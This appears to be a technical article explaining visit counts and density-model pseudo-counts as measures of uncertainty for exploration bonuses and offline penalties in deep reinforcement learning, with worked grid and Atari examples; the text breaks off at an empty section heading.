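# Pseudo-counts and hashed visit counts as measures of state uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning

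## Why does a visit count measure what an agent does not know?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error, and its knowledge of a situation comes largely from having been there. A visit count, written $N(s)$ or $N(s,a)$, is the number of times the program has encountered a situation $s$, or taken an action $a$ in that situation. A low count means the program has little evidence about that situation or action. Researchers use counts either to steer a program towards what it has rarely tried or to keep it away. Counts are of little use for either purpose when the program's input comes from a camera or a set of sensors, because almost no situation then occurs twice. Researchers instead use an estimate called a pseudo-count, which they have built from probability models, hash functions and neural networks.

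### States, rewards and values

The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent is in a state, picks an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to the next state. The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the expected return, which for a task without a fixed end is the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

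An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four grid and moves one cell at a time. Entering the top-right corner always gives a reward of 1. Entering the top-left corner gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability $p$ that the agent does not know, and 0 otherwise. Either corner ends the episode. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected return is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ for the six moves to the top right and $0.9^2p = 0.81p$ for the three moves to the top left. The top left is the better destination if $p$ exceeds about 0.73.

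These numbers are values. The value function $V(s)$ gives the expected return from a state under some policy, and the action value $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected return from taking action $a$ first. The best achievable action values satisfy the Bellman equation, here as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write it, with $s'$ for the next state:

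$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Now suppose the true $p$ is 0.8, so the top left is better. An agent that has gone there twice and collected one payment estimates $p$ at 0.5. If it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, it will go to the top right forever. Two visits to the top left yield at most one payment 36% of the time, so this can easily happen. To avoid it, the agent has to spend some episodes checking the top left, which loses reward if its first estimate was right. This is the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Occasional random actions would eventually bring the agent back to the top left, but they don't take into account that it has been there only twice.

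### The inverse square root

Suppose the payments at a cell are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of $n$ payments has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the average and divides the variance by $n^2$, so the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Quadrupling the number of visits therefore halves the typical error. In the top-left corner, $\sigma$ is 0.4, so the typical error is 0.2 after four visits and 0.04 after a hundred. The break-even point of 0.73 is only 0.07 below the true mean, so the agent needs about 130 visits before that gap is twice the typical error.

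The agent does not know $\sigma$ either. A result called the Hoeffding bound gets round this for rewards between 0 and 1. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use it to put an interval around the average reward of each state and action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}}$$

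of the average. At 95% confidence the margin is 1.36 after one visit, which is no information at all about a number between 0 and 1. It is 0.14 after a hundred visits and 0.07 after four hundred. Once someone has chosen $\delta$, the count is the only quantity left in the formula, and that is the whole case for treating a count as a measure of ignorance.

A visit count tracks epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that would remain however much data the agent had. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) splits the variance of a prediction into an aleatoric part, the average spread of outcomes once the model is known, and an epistemic part, the spread that comes from not knowing the model. After a hundred visits to the top-left corner, the aleatoric part is 0.16 and will stay there, because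 the next payment is still random. The epistemic part is about 0.0016 and still falling. Haußmann and colleagues warn against the common mistake of classing a shrinking error bar as aleatoric, since it shrinks as uncertainty about a parameter falls.

A visit count is an imperfect measure of what an agent does not know. The top-right corner gives a reward of 1 every time, so one visit reveals all there is to know about its reward, yet a count treats the two corners alike. The Hoeffding margin is a worst case over all reward distributions, so any bonus based on the count alone is also pessimistic. The division into two kinds of uncertainty is itself a modelling convention, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) say in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. If a clock determined the top-left rewards and the agent could read the clock, it could learn to predict much of what had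 seemed random.

A sharper objection to the phrase "more data" is that it doesn't specify where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two places, where all the data come from the first and a hidden bit affects only what happens at the second. No amount of data from the first place reduces the uncertainty about the second, but one observation at the second removes it entirely. Likewise, in the grid, a thousand trips to the top right leave $p$ as unknown as before. This is a reason to keep a separate count for each state instead of a single tally of experience. It also matters for every method that lets a visit to one state count partly as a visit to another.

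### Adding the count to the reward

Strehl and Littman turned the interval into an algorithm, Model-Based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus, or MBIE-EB. The agent keeps three things for each state and action: the average reward so far $\hat R(s,a)$, the observed frequencies of next states $\hat T(s' \mid s,a)$, and the count. After each update it solves

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

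and takes the action with the largest $\tilde Q$. Without the last term this is the Bellman equation on the agent's own estimates. The last term is the exploration bonus, and the constant $\beta$ sets its size. Because the bonus sits inside the equation, it flows backwards through the values: a familiar cell next to an unfamiliar one also becomes attractive.

With $\beta = 0.5$, and ignoring the small bonuses on the frequently visited cells along the way, suppose the agent has entered the top-left corner twice, with an average reward of 0.5, and the top-right corner fifty times. The top left now scores $0.81 \times (0.5 + 0.35) \approx 0.69$ and the top right $0.59 \times (1 + 0.07) \approx 0.63$. The agent goes back to the top left, and keeps going back as long as that corner's score stays higher.

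The proof that this works relies on optimism. If $\beta$ is large enough, then with high probability $\tilde Q$ is never below the true optimal value. An agent that follows this optimistic estimate either does nearly as well as the best policy or soon reaches a state and action it has rarely tried, which can happen only a limited number of times before every count is high. Strehl and Littman show that $\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\ln(2|S||A|m/\delta)/2}$ suffices, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $m$ caps the number of visits that the algorithm uses. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the bonus must cover errors about the next state as well as the reward, and a value can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

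That constant is too large to use in practice. For the sixteen-cell grid with $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 24, so a state-action pair with a hundred visits still gets a bonus of 2.4, more than twice the largest possible reward. The bound on the number of poor steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, is $|S|^2|A|/(\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall in value. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about a trillion steps for this small grid. Practitioners keep the form of the bonus and tune its size. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), who introduced pseudo-counts from density models in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, chose 0.05 for Atari games after a coarse search.

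The shape of the bonus matters. A bonus of $\beta/N$, which some work has used, shrinks faster than the error it is supposed to cover, so unlucky early results can still make the agent avoid a good action permanently. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus stays below $\beta/N$ can provide the kind of guarantee of near-optimal learning that MBIE-EB does.

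Solving the whole equation after each update is practical only for small, finite problems. Agents built on deep networks instead add the bonus to the reward and let ordinary training spread it. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) point out in *#Exploration*, a study of counting with hash codes, that with this approach the bonus spreads at limited speed, and the agent has to reach a new state by chance before receiving a bonus for it.

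### Subtracting it

Subtracting $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ instead of adding it makes the agent cautious. The bonus becomes a novelty penalty, and the estimate becomes a lower confidence bound, which is the value minus a margin that shrinks as the count grows. In the grid, the top left falls to $0.81 \times (0.5 - 0.35) \approx 0.12$ and the top right to $0.59 \times (1 - 0.07) \approx 0.55$, so the agent chooses the top right, which it has visited more often. If both corners had fifty visits and the top left had an average reward of 0.8, the agent would choose the top left under either sign. The choice between bonus and penalty matters less as counts rise.

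The cautious version belongs mainly to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset without interacting further with the environment. Hospital records are a typical case, since nobody will let a half-trained program experiment with treatments on patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) explains why the bonus must be subtracted here instead of added. An agent that overrates an action online will take it, get the real return and correct itself, but an offline agent never gets that correction. Suppose $p$ were really 0.2 and the dataset held two visits to the top left, both lucky. The plain estimate is $0.81 \times 1$, and an agent that trusts it will choose the worse corner every time. With the penalty, the estimate drops to 0.52, below the 0.55 of the top right. The drawback is that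 the same penalty can make the agent reject a corner whose good record is accurate. When that trade-off is worthwhile is a question for the theory of cautious agents.

### When nothing repeats

All of this assumes a table with one row per state. If the state is instead an image from a camera above the grid, a flicker of the lamp changes some pixels and puts the agent in a state it has never visited, even though it is standing in the same cell. A robot that reads its position to a tenth of a millimetre has the same problem. Bellemare and colleagues observe that in large domains the count of a state is almost always zero. If each new image counts as a first visit, each earns the same bonus $\beta$, and the bonus no longer distinguishes a new room from a change in lighting. The penalty fails in the same way, because an action almost identical to one in the dataset has the same count of zero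 as an action unlike any of them.

A substitute must therefore generalise, so that a visit to one state also raises the count of similar states. Tang and colleagues describe the aim as merging similar states while counting distant ones separately. These demands conflict, because merging more states hides more of the new ones, while merging none makes every state look new. Similarity in pixels is not enough to decide which states to merge, since a key that opens the next door may occupy a tiny patch of the screen. Young's construction shows the risk of pooling two states, which assumes that experience of one is informative about the other. If that assumption is wrong, the count will overstate what the agent knows.

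The estimate should also grow in proportion to real visits. If the pseudo-count is a tenth of the true count in every state, a smaller $\beta$ compensates exactly. But if the factor varies between states, a state whose visits register at a hundredth of the rate earns ten times the bonus of an equally familiar one. And if the pseudo-count grew as the square of the true count, the bonus would shrink as $1/N$, the rate that Kolter and Ng ruled out. Bellemare and colleagues checked their own estimate against a similar list of requirements: it should be roughly zero for novel events, credible in size, faithful to the order of frequencies, linear on average in the real count, and robust to changes in the agent's behaviour.

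### One model or several

The usual way to measure uncertainty in deep learning is with an ensemble rather than a count. An ensemble is several networks that start from different random weights and train on the same task. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so their disagreement serves as the measure. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for quality. *UfM* (2026), a paper on estimating depth from images, notes that an ensemble of size N needs N training runs, N sets of weights and N passes per image. A single-model method computes its uncertainty measure from one estimator.

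Ensembles have a drawback besides the computation they require. Young proves that when networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement can equal the random noise of their starting weights, with a scale set by a training hyperparameter rather than by the evidence. An exact count at least has a formula relating it to the error of an average. However, *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) notes that a suitable ensemble's predictions can themselves yield pseudo-counts.

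Random network distillation (RND) is the single-model method most often compared with pseudo-counts in experiments. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) freeze a network $f$ with random weights and train a second network $\hat f$ to copy its output on the states that the agent visits. They measure a state's novelty by the copying error, $\|\hat f(s) - f(s)\|^2$. In a small test on handwritten digits, the error on unseen images of a digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, which is how a novelty score should behave.

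*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks, the expected error of random network distillation matches the variance of a deep ensemble, up to a constant factor. Real networks are finite, so the proof does not directly cover them. The error is also not a visit count, because it comes in arbitrary units and is not guaranteed to fall as one over the number of visits. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that the method's bonus is already uneven across states at the start of training, when every state is equally new.

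## How does a density model yield a count?

A density model assigns every state a probability, which it learns from the states the agent has seen so far. The simplest density model is a table of frequencies. If a state has come up 4 times in 100 steps, its probability is 0.04, and multiplying by 100 gives back the count. More elaborate models also give some probability to states that have never occurred but resemble ones that have. Pseudo-counts need that kind of generalisation, but multiplying the probability by the number of steps no longer gives the right count. For example, if a model gives each pixel's actual value a probability of 0.99, the probability of a 1,764-pixel image is $0.99^{1764}$, or about 2 in 100 million. After a million steps, the multiplication gives 0.02 visits, even if the agent sees that image constantly.

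Bellemare and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much the probability changes when the model trains on the state once more. The relative change is large for a new state and shrinks to almost nothing as the state becomes familiar.

### Two equations with two unknowns

Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model gives a state now, and $\rho'$ the probability it gives the same state just after training on it one more time. Bellemare and colleagues call $\rho'$ the recoding probability. They then treat both numbers as if they came from an imaginary table of counts, with an unknown count $\hat N$ for the state and an unknown total $\hat n$ for all states. One more sighting adds one to each:

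$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

The first equation gives $\hat N = \rho\hat n$. Putting that into the second gives $\rho'(\hat n + 1) = \rho\hat n + 1$, so $\hat n = (1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$ and

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

With 4 visits in 100 steps, a frequency table has $\rho = 0.04$ and $\rho' = 5/101 \approx 0.0495$. The formula then returns exactly the total $\hat n = 100$ and the count 4. For other models, $\hat n$ need not equal the number of steps the agent has taken, so the method also works when probabilities are tiny. If one more sighting of the 1,764-pixel image raises its probability by one per cent, the pseudo-count is about 100, however small the initial probability.

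The relative change has a name of its own. Prediction gain is $\mathrm{PG} = \log\rho' - \log\rho$, and it gives a convenient approximation to the count:

$$\hat N \approx \frac{1}{e^{\mathrm{PG}} - 1}$$

In the example, the prediction gain is 0.213, and the approximation gives a count of 4.21 instead of 4 because it leaves out the factor $1-\rho'$. It overstates the count by 5% here and would double it for a state with a recoding probability of one half, but the error is negligible for images. The word "recoding" comes from data compression, where an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for something of probability $p$. The state in the example takes 4.64 bits before the extra training step and 4.34 after it. Prediction gain is this reduction, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units) instead of bits.

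The same derivation works for pairs of states and actions, as *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) shows. It also works for models that begin with made-up experience. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives the example of a table with four labels, each starting with a count of one. After $t$ observations, $N$ of them with a given label, the probabilities are $\rho = (N+1)/(t+4)$ and $\rho' = (N+2)/(t+5)$, and the formula returns $N+1$.

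A density model that generalises can give a positive pseudo-count to a state the agent has never visited. Suppose a camera watches the grid from the previous section for 100 steps. The agent spends 20 of them in one particular cell, always with the lamp on, and the lamp is off for 10 steps while the agent is elsewhere. A crude density model assumes that cell and lamp are independent and multiplies their frequencies. For the cell with the lamp on, it gives $\rho = 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and a pseudo-count of 19.9, almost exactly the 20 real visits. For the same cell with the lamp off, which has never occurred, it gives $\rho = 0.02$ and a pseudo-count of 7.4. Counting this state as partly familiar is correct if the lamp is irrelevant, but if the lamp signals that the floor is electrified, the agent knows far less than a count of 7 suggests. The pseudo-count is the same in both cases because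 the formula only carries over the density model's assumptions about which states are alike.

### When training fails to raise the probability

The derivation assumes that training on a state makes it more probable. A density model is learning-positive if $\rho' \ge \rho$ for every state and possible history. Frequency tables meet this condition, with or without starting counts. Weighted mixtures of fixed probability distributions also meet it if each observation shifts weight towards the distributions that predicted it best.

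If the condition fails and training on a state lowers its probability, the pseudo-count is negative. For example, if the probability falls from 0.040 to 0.039, the count is about −38, so the square root in the bonus has no real value. This can happen with a neural network when a training step overshoots. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) replaced any negative prediction gain with zero.

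If the prediction gain is zero and the probability is positive, the denominator is zero, so the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus vanishes. That is roughly right for a state the model has learned thoroughly. But if the model has stopped learning for some other reason, such as a learning rate set to zero, every state with positive probability gets an infinite pseudo-count, including states the model predicts badly. Because the formula measures how much the model still changes, it measures experience only if the model keeps learning at a suitable rate.

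When a state has zero probability both before and after the extra training step, the equations give a count of zero with an infinite total. When one sighting raises the probability from below 1 to exactly 1, they have no solution. Bellemare and colleagues attribute both cases to badly behaved models. A count of zero would also make the bonus infinite, so in their Atari experiments they used $\beta/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, a completely new state gets a bonus of 0.5.

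### Information gain and the size of the bonus

Before pseudo-counts, curiosity researchers often rewarded agents for information gain, which is how much an observation changes a model's beliefs. The definition requires a mixture model, which holds several candidate density models and a weight for each. Seeing a state shifts weight towards the candidates that gave it a high probability. Information gain is how far the new weights are from the old, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.

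Bellemare and colleagues prove that if all the candidates are learning-positive, then

$$\mathrm{IG} \;\le\; \mathrm{PG} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\hat N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{PG} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N}}$$

Suppose a mixture has two fixed candidates with equal weights, where one assigns a probability of 0.1 to a state and the other assigns 0.3. The mixture then assigns it 0.2. After one sighting of the state, the weights become 0.25 and 0.75, and the mixture's probability rises to 0.25. The information gain is 0.13, the prediction gain is 0.22, and the pseudo-count is 3, so the two upper bounds are 0.33 and 0.58.

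The left-hand inequality holds because prediction gain equals information gain plus two terms that cannot be negative. The first is the divergence between the weights after one sighting of a state and after a second. The second is the average prediction gain of the candidates, which is zero here because they are fixed. For the next inequality, the pseudo-count formula rearranges to $1/\hat N = (e^{\mathrm{PG}}-1)/(1-\rho')$. The numerator is at least $\mathrm{PG}$ because $e^x - 1$ is never less than $x$, and dividing by $1-\rho'$ cannot make it smaller.

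The theorem matters because a bonus that shrinks as $1/N$ is too small to guarantee near-optimal learning. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, prove this for every bonus bounded by $\beta/N^p$ with $p$ above one half. Their counterexample is a choice between two levers. The better lever pays 1 with probability 3/4, which the agent doesn't know, and otherwise pays nothing. The other lever pays a fixed, known amount slightly below 3/4. With $p = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the fixed payment is about 0.70. After 22 pulls of the better lever, there is at least a 15% chance that its average payment plus its bonus has fallen below 0.70. The agent then switches to the fixed lever, learns nothing new from it, and never goes back.

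In the tabular case, the pseudo-count equals the real count, so information gain and prediction gain are both at most $1/N$. Kolter and Ng's result therefore applies to an agent that receives either as its bonus, however large the constant multiplying the bonus. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that such agents explore too little and that $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is the better bonus. They also compared the bonuses on 60 Atari games, where prediction gain did well early but $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ was ahead after 200 million frames.

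This case against information gain is weaker than it may look. Kolter and Ng themselves proposed a bonus of $\beta/(1+N)$, and they prove that it soon performs nearly as well as the best policy for an agent that starts from a given prior belief and maximises expected reward over a fixed horizon. By that standard, exploring until the true optimum is certain can waste time. In a five-state test problem, with $\beta$ tuned separately for each method, their bonus earned more reward than MBIE-EB's inverse-square-root bonus. They note that the lever problem is extreme and that the loss is small even there.

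The $1/N$ rate is also specific to the tabular case, where experience in one state gives no information about another. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a rate of $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$ for information gain about smooth dynamics in a continuous space, where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ the degree of smoothness. With $d=6$ and $\alpha=2$, the rate is $n^{-1/5}$, slower than an inverse square root. Bellemare and colleagues said they were confident that pseudo-counts could support guarantees outside the tabular case, but their paper doesn't prove any.

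Even a bonus that decays at the right rate may not send the agent to the most useful place. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* puts its four-label table, where the count is correct apart from the starting count, in a small alarm task in which the agent can begin with an informative inspection. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, each policy that maximises the expected sum of inverse-square-root bonuses skips the inspection. The bonus rewards the agent for seeing all the labels often, not for finding out what it needs to know.

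### A density model for Atari frames

To extend counts from tables to images, Bellemare and colleagues needed a density model that learns quickly from a stream of frames. They built one from a data-compression algorithm called Context Tree Switching, or CTS. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) introduced the algorithm to predict the next bit in a sequence from the bits just before it. Choosing how many earlier bits to use is difficult because a long context is more informative but has occurred only a few times.

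The algorithm keeps a tally for contexts of every length up to a limit, instead of choosing one length. If a context has preceded $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the predicted probability of a one is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, so three ones and no zeros give 0.875. The algorithm then mixes these predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and the context length with the most weight can change as the tallies grow. Contexts of up to five bits can be divided up in 458,330 ways, but a recursive formula mixes over all the possible divisions with work proportional only to the maximum length.

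*Skip Context Tree Switching* (Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie, 2014) extended context tree switching (CTS) and used it to predict Atari screens from earlier screens. The density model for pseudo-counts instead models each frame on its own. It first converts the frame to greyscale, shrinks it from 210 by 160 pixels to 42 by 42, and reduces the shades to eight. Each of the 1,764 positions has its own CTS model, which gives the probability of the shade there based on up to four neighbours: the pixel to the left and the three nearest pixels in the row above. The product of these 1,764 probabilities is the probability of the frame.

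Including neighbouring pixels improves the model's predictions considerably. A tutorial on notebook.community by one of the model's developers trains several versions on 20 full-size frames of the Atari game Freeway and reports how many bytes each would need to encode a frame. A version based only on colour frequencies needs 11,588 bytes. Adding the four neighbours reduces this to 674, compared with 1,268 for PNG, which encodes each frame separately. A version with a wider set of neighbours needs 238. Giving each position its own model, as the pseudo-count version does, predicts the background correctly almost immediately but is less accurate overall at this stage, because each position has only 20 training examples.

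Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged that this was a primitive image model even in 2016. They chose it because it works by counting and so learns very fast. Its prediction gain for a frame can also be computed without changing its counts. Most density models have to evaluate the state, train on it and evaluate it again, and Ostrovski and colleagues warn that doing so at every step can require a prohibitive amount of computation. This has limited the method's use elsewhere. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses counts to guide a language model's reasoning, gets them from a coin flip network as a lighter alternative. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) makes the same choice, partly because training on a single prompt and response changes a large language model's probabilities too little to measure easily.

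### Counting chickens in Freeway

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy road. Each time the chicken reaches the top of the screen, the score goes up and the chicken returns to the bottom. Bellemare and colleagues used the game to check whether their pseudo-counts behave like counts. They tracked the pseudo-count for reaching the top and, for comparison, the one for the chicken's starting position.

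The chicken followed a script instead of being controlled by a learning agent. It waited for 250,000 frames, walked up for 250,000, then repeated both steps. The abrupt changes test whether the estimate still works after a change in behaviour, which matters because a learning agent changes its behaviour all the time. The cars are also in different places at each crossing, so the model has to recognise a crossing even though the same frame never appears twice.

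The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly linearly while the chicken was crossing. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position throughout, which is correct because crossings were much rarer. It was robust to the switches between waiting and walking, but it rose slightly during the second wait, when the chicken never crossed. Frames with the chicken at the bottom share most of their pixels with frames with the chicken at the top, so each frame of waiting counted as a small fraction of a crossing.

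The pseudo-counts were less accurate in size. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, a ratio of 109 to 1. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers and had a different ratio, so no single $\beta$ gives both states the bonus they would get from their real counts. The demonstration also covers only one game and one event that the researchers chose, and they judged by eye that the growth was linear. It is good evidence that the estimate rises and falls in sensible places, but much weaker evidence that a pseudo-count of 50 means the same thing in two different states.

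### What the ratio of pseudo-count to real count tends to

Bellemare and colleagues also prove a theorem that accounts for the missing visits. Suppose that the frequency of each state approaches some value $\mu(s)$ as the number of steps $n$ grows. The theorem makes two assumptions about the density model.

One concerns its probabilities. The model's probability for a state, divided by the state's actual frequency, must settle down to a fixed number $r(s)$. The model can be permanently wrong about a state, but only by a constant factor. The other concerns its speed of learning. Take the amount by which one more visit raises the model's probability, and divide it by the amount by which the same visit raises the actual frequency. This must settle down to a positive number $\dot r(s)$. Since one visit moves a frequency by an amount that shrinks as $1/n$, the model's own steps must shrink at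 that rate too. Then

$$\frac{\hat N(s)}{N(s)} \;\to\; \frac{r(s)}{\dot r(s)} \cdot \frac{1-\mu(s)\,r(s)}{1-\mu(s)}$$

For a rare state whose model probability is also small, the last factor is close to 1 and the ratio is $r/\dot r$. A model that gives such a state half the right probability, and changes that probability half as much as it should after each visit, still produces the right count. For a frequency table with starting counts, $r$ and $\dot r$ are both 1 and the pseudo-count approaches the real count, provided the starting counts have a finite sum and the state keeps occurring in a fixed share of steps.

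The theorem also shows how an image model's pseudo-count can fall far below the real count. This happens, for example, when an event changes ten pixels together but the model predicts each pixel separately. One sighting of the event raises all ten pixel probabilities, so the proportional rise in the probability of the whole picture is about ten times what it would be in a table. The formula gives a lower pseudo-count when this rise is larger. If the event occurs in 1% of frames, the pseudo-count tends to 0.10 of the real count. If it occurs in 90% of frames, the fraction is 0.65. Both pseudo-counts are too low, and the ratio between them is also wrong, as in Freeway. Predicting pixels from their neighbours reduces the problem, because the first changed pixel can then be used to predict the rest. The CTS model does this, but it predicts each pixel from only four neighbours and cannot directly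 link distant pixels.

The theorem doesn't cover states that never occur, because their actual frequency is zero and the model's probability cannot be a multiple of zero. These can be the states an explorer most needs to find. If the lamp example runs for 1,000 steps instead of 100 and every proportion stays the same, the pseudo-count for the cell with the lamp off rises from 7.4 to about 75, even though the agent has never been in that state.

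A model can also easily violate the assumption about speed. Bellemare and colleagues consider one that moves each probability a small step towards the latest observation, with a step size of $n^{-2/3}$ instead of $1/n$. Its probabilities converge to the right values, but $\dot r$ is infinite and the ratio of pseudo-count to real count falls to zero. After a million steps, a state that has occurred 10,000 times has a pseudo-count of about 100. The bonus is then ten times too large, and the error keeps growing. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that such pseudo-counts may still be useful, although they no longer correspond to numbers of visits. For this reason, neural density models such as PixelCNN, which Ostrovski and colleagues trained with a constant learning rate, need a separate correction.

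## How do errors in the density model distort the count?

Errors in the density model can make a pseudo-count too high or too low. A count that is too high makes the state look too familiar, so an exploring agent gets too small a bonus for visiting it, and a cautious agent gets too small a penalty for relying on it. A count that is too low makes the state look too new, so the exploring agent keeps returning to a state it has already visited often, and the cautious agent rejects an action that its data support.

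Counts that are too high harm exploration more than counts that are too low. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* derives how wrong counts affect the guarantee for MBIE-EB. If every count is half the true one, the bound on the number of poor steps doubles. If every count is too high, the guarantee itself becomes less reliable. One example is the four-by-four grid with four actions, a cap of 100 visits per state-action pair and a tolerated failure probability of 10%. Counts that are 11% too high raise the bound on that probability to 21%, and counts that are a third too high raise it to 99.6%. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual probabilities may be lower.

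A larger $\beta$ can compensate for errors in the pseudo-counts if those errors have known limits. If every pseudo-count lies between half and double the true count, multiplying $\beta$ by $\sqrt2$ restores the guarantee but can require up to four times as many steps. No multiple of $\beta$ restores it when an unvisited state has a large pseudo-count.

### Combinations that never occurred

Suppose a state has two features, each either 0 or 1. In 100 steps, the agent has been in state (0,0) 50 times and in state (1,1) 50 times. A density model that treats the features as independent, like the earlier model of the cell and the lamp, gives every combination a probability of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. One visit to (0,1) would raise both of its frequencies to 51/101 and their product to 0.25498. The pseudo-count of this never-visited state is then

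$$\hat N = \frac{0.25 \times (1 - 0.25498)}{0.25498 - 0.25} \approx 37$$

The calculation is the same for (0,0) and (1,1), so they also get 37, which means a state with 50 visits gets the same count as a state with none.

For the visited states, this agrees with the limit theorem of Bellemare and colleagues. The model assigns (0,0) a probability of half its actual frequency, so $r = 0.5$. One more visit raises the actual frequency and the model's probability by almost the same amount, about 0.005, so $\dot r = 1$. The predicted ratio of pseudo-count to real count is $0.5 \times 0.75/0.5 = 0.75$, or 37.5 visits out of 50. This error is harmless because it makes the bonus 15% too large in both states, which a slightly smaller $\beta$ corrects. The error in the unvisited state is a problem because, if the agent uses the Atari formula with its 0.01 under the root, the bonus should be $10\beta$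 but is only about $0.16\beta$. As with the lamp, the false count grows with the data, reaching about 3,750 after 10,000 steps.

The error does at least as much harm when the count is used to set a penalty. Suppose the first feature is a patient's condition and the second is the treatment, in hospital records where doctors always gave treatment 0 for condition 0 and treatment 1 for condition 1. The pair (0,1) is then a treatment that nobody has tried on that condition, but the penalty, which exists to discourage such untried choices, is as small as the standard treatment's.

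Multiplying feature frequencies is still attractive because it takes little computation and needs little data. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin et al., 2017) builds such a density model for agents that estimate value as a weighted sum of fixed features. It counts those same features, on the argument that two states are alike for the agent's purposes only if they share what determines value. The model keeps one frequency table per feature, so the computation at each step depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Each table starts with half an imaginary observation of each possible feature value, so a feature value seen $N$ times in $t$ steps has probability $(N+\tfrac12)/(t+1)$.

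In one worked example, the agent has seen the feature vector (0,1,0) three times. The model gives the unseen vector (1,1,0) a probability of about 0.1 and the unseen vector (1,0,1) about 0.002. The pseudo-count formula converts these to 0.49 and 0.08 visits, compared with 3.07 for the vector seen three times. This is sensible generalisation, because the vector with one new feature value gets a higher count than the vector with three.

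Martin and colleagues also prove that the simpler count $t\rho$, the number of steps times the probability, never exceeds a state's total similarity to past states. The similarity of two states is the share of features on which they agree. A state unlike everything before it must therefore have a low count. The bound does not prevent the error above, because comparing states one feature at a time cannot reveal a new combination of features. The new state (0,1) agrees with each of the 100 past states on one feature out of two, for a total similarity of 50. State (0,0) has the same total, because it agrees fully with 50 of the past states and not at all with the rest.

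Adding a third feature that records whether the first two are equal corrects this error. With the starting counts used by Martin and colleagues, the pseudo-count of (0,1) then drops to about 0.5, while those of the visited states stay near 38. However, the designer has to know which combinations of features matter, because adding features freely causes the opposite error.

Martin and colleagues' feature set for Atari screens has many active features in the game Freeway, and many of these have no bearing on crossing the road. With $\beta = 0.05$, the agent stood still and collected bonuses for new arrangements of traffic. It scored 0, against 29.9 for the same agent with occasional random actions and no bonus. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.035 raised its score above that baseline. Martin and colleagues take this result as support for counting only task-relevant features, but it is also evidence against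 their own method, because they used these same features to estimate value. They also acknowledge that the method needs fixed features, while a deep network's features change as it learns.

### States that share a probability

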